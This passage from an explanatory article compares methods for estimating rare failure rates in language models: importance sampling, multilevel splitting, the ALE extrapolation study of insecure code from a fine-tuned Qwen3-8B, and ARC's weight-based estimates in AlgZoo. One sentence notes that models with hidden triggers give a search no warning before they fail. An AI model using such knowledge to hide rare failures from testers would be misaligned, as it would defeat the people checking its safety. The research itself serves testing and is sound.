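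| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token gradients | **1.37** | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | **1.65** | **1.48** |

The first row represents random sampling, from which a tester would learn almost nothing about such rare tokens. Importance sampling did best at every size, but even its lowest average loss is close to the loss for a tenfold overestimate. Wu and Hilton suggest that the random walk did better on larger models because these respond more to combinations of tokens. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one model of each size, and in the two-layer model each of the two methods did better on four distributions.

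### How the scoring changes the ranking

The loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, which happened often. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also corrected an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

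Parulekar and Liu added a method based on multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 internal vectors and keeps the 40% that come closest to making the target the top choice. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats. If it reaches the target after 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million.

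These are the average losses for the four-layer model. The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, adjusted | Similar cost in both directions | Underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token gradients | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | **1.48** | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 2.16 | 47 | **857** |
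| Multilevel splitting | Not tested | **28** | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods fell to the bottom of the ranking, because they often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero. How much this worsens their scores depends partly on the penalty chosen for a zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, which helped it in the last column.

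A weakness of the methods that work on internal vectors is that their estimates depend on assumptions about vectors that no sampled input produced. Parulekar and Liu tested different assumptions for 12 tokens on hexadecimal strings. When splitting assumed a normal distribution, its estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were too low by a factor of at least 1,000. With the default distribution, which makes extreme values more common, only one estimate was that low. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition.

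The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens that appeared least often, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition, even with similar penalties for overestimates and underestimates.

### A measured case of missed failures

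In these experiments, the input was random and the model always gave its most probable answer. A model that samples its answers can also fail occasionally on a fixed prompt. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated such failure rates for versions of the language model Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write secure code.

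They reversed the change this training had made to the model's token probabilities, and kept shifting the probabilities in that reverse direction until insecure code became common. They checked 1,024 answers from the altered model. They used the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how fast the failure rate was changing, and extrapolated back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

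Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same answers. This worked about as well on short expressions, whose failures take a single form. But on one task that required a whole function, the altered model produced none of the failing programs found in the direct count. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of that rate, so the error could not be detected from the width of the interval. Extrapolation gave 1.31 times the measured rate on this task, but only 12% of the measured rate on another.

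### What an exact rule would make easier

An algorithmic task would remove some of these difficulties, most clearly because a few lines of code can recognise every failure. Security tests are less reliable. For two of the models that Reichherzer and colleagues tested, every program that failed in the direct count loaded the file with a safe method but didn't catch a certain error, so the test rejected it without showing that it was unsafe.

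The tester also chooses the distribution p, so the importance weights can be computed exactly. A search for failures can use the gap between the model's score for the correct digit and its highest score for a wrong one as a guide. Two ten-digit numbers have 20 digits between them, so there are only 180 possible single-digit changes, and a search could try them all instead of relying on gradients.

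Finding the class of failures can still be hard. A search that changes one digit at a time works only if the gap shrinks as the search approaches a failure. If an adder fails only when six neighbouring columns all sum to nine, the gap may hardly change until most of them do. In the models with hidden triggers, the gap does not shrink before a failure. The known failures of other models can also be a poor guide to choosing q.

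Finding one failure also doesn't establish the failure rate. A single wrong ten-digit sum proves that an adder isn't exact, but by itself it shows only that the failure rate is at least 1 in 10²⁰. As Wu and Hilton note, a search can produce an estimate only if the tester can calculate how likely the search was to draw each input. Conversely, a probability can sometimes be estimated even when no example can be found. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of getting that output, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

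It may also be possible to calculate a failure rate from a model's weights. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this idea to algorithmic tasks. One recurrent network with 10 parameters has to find the position of the smaller of two numbers. When the numbers are close, it in effect multiplies each by a slightly different factor before comparing them. In the regions where this matters, the two factors agree to about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for normally distributed inputs. This estimate is very close to the measured rate, and random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate. The approach has so far not worked for a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has set an open challenge to estimate that network's accuracy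 from its weights as efficiently as random sampling does.
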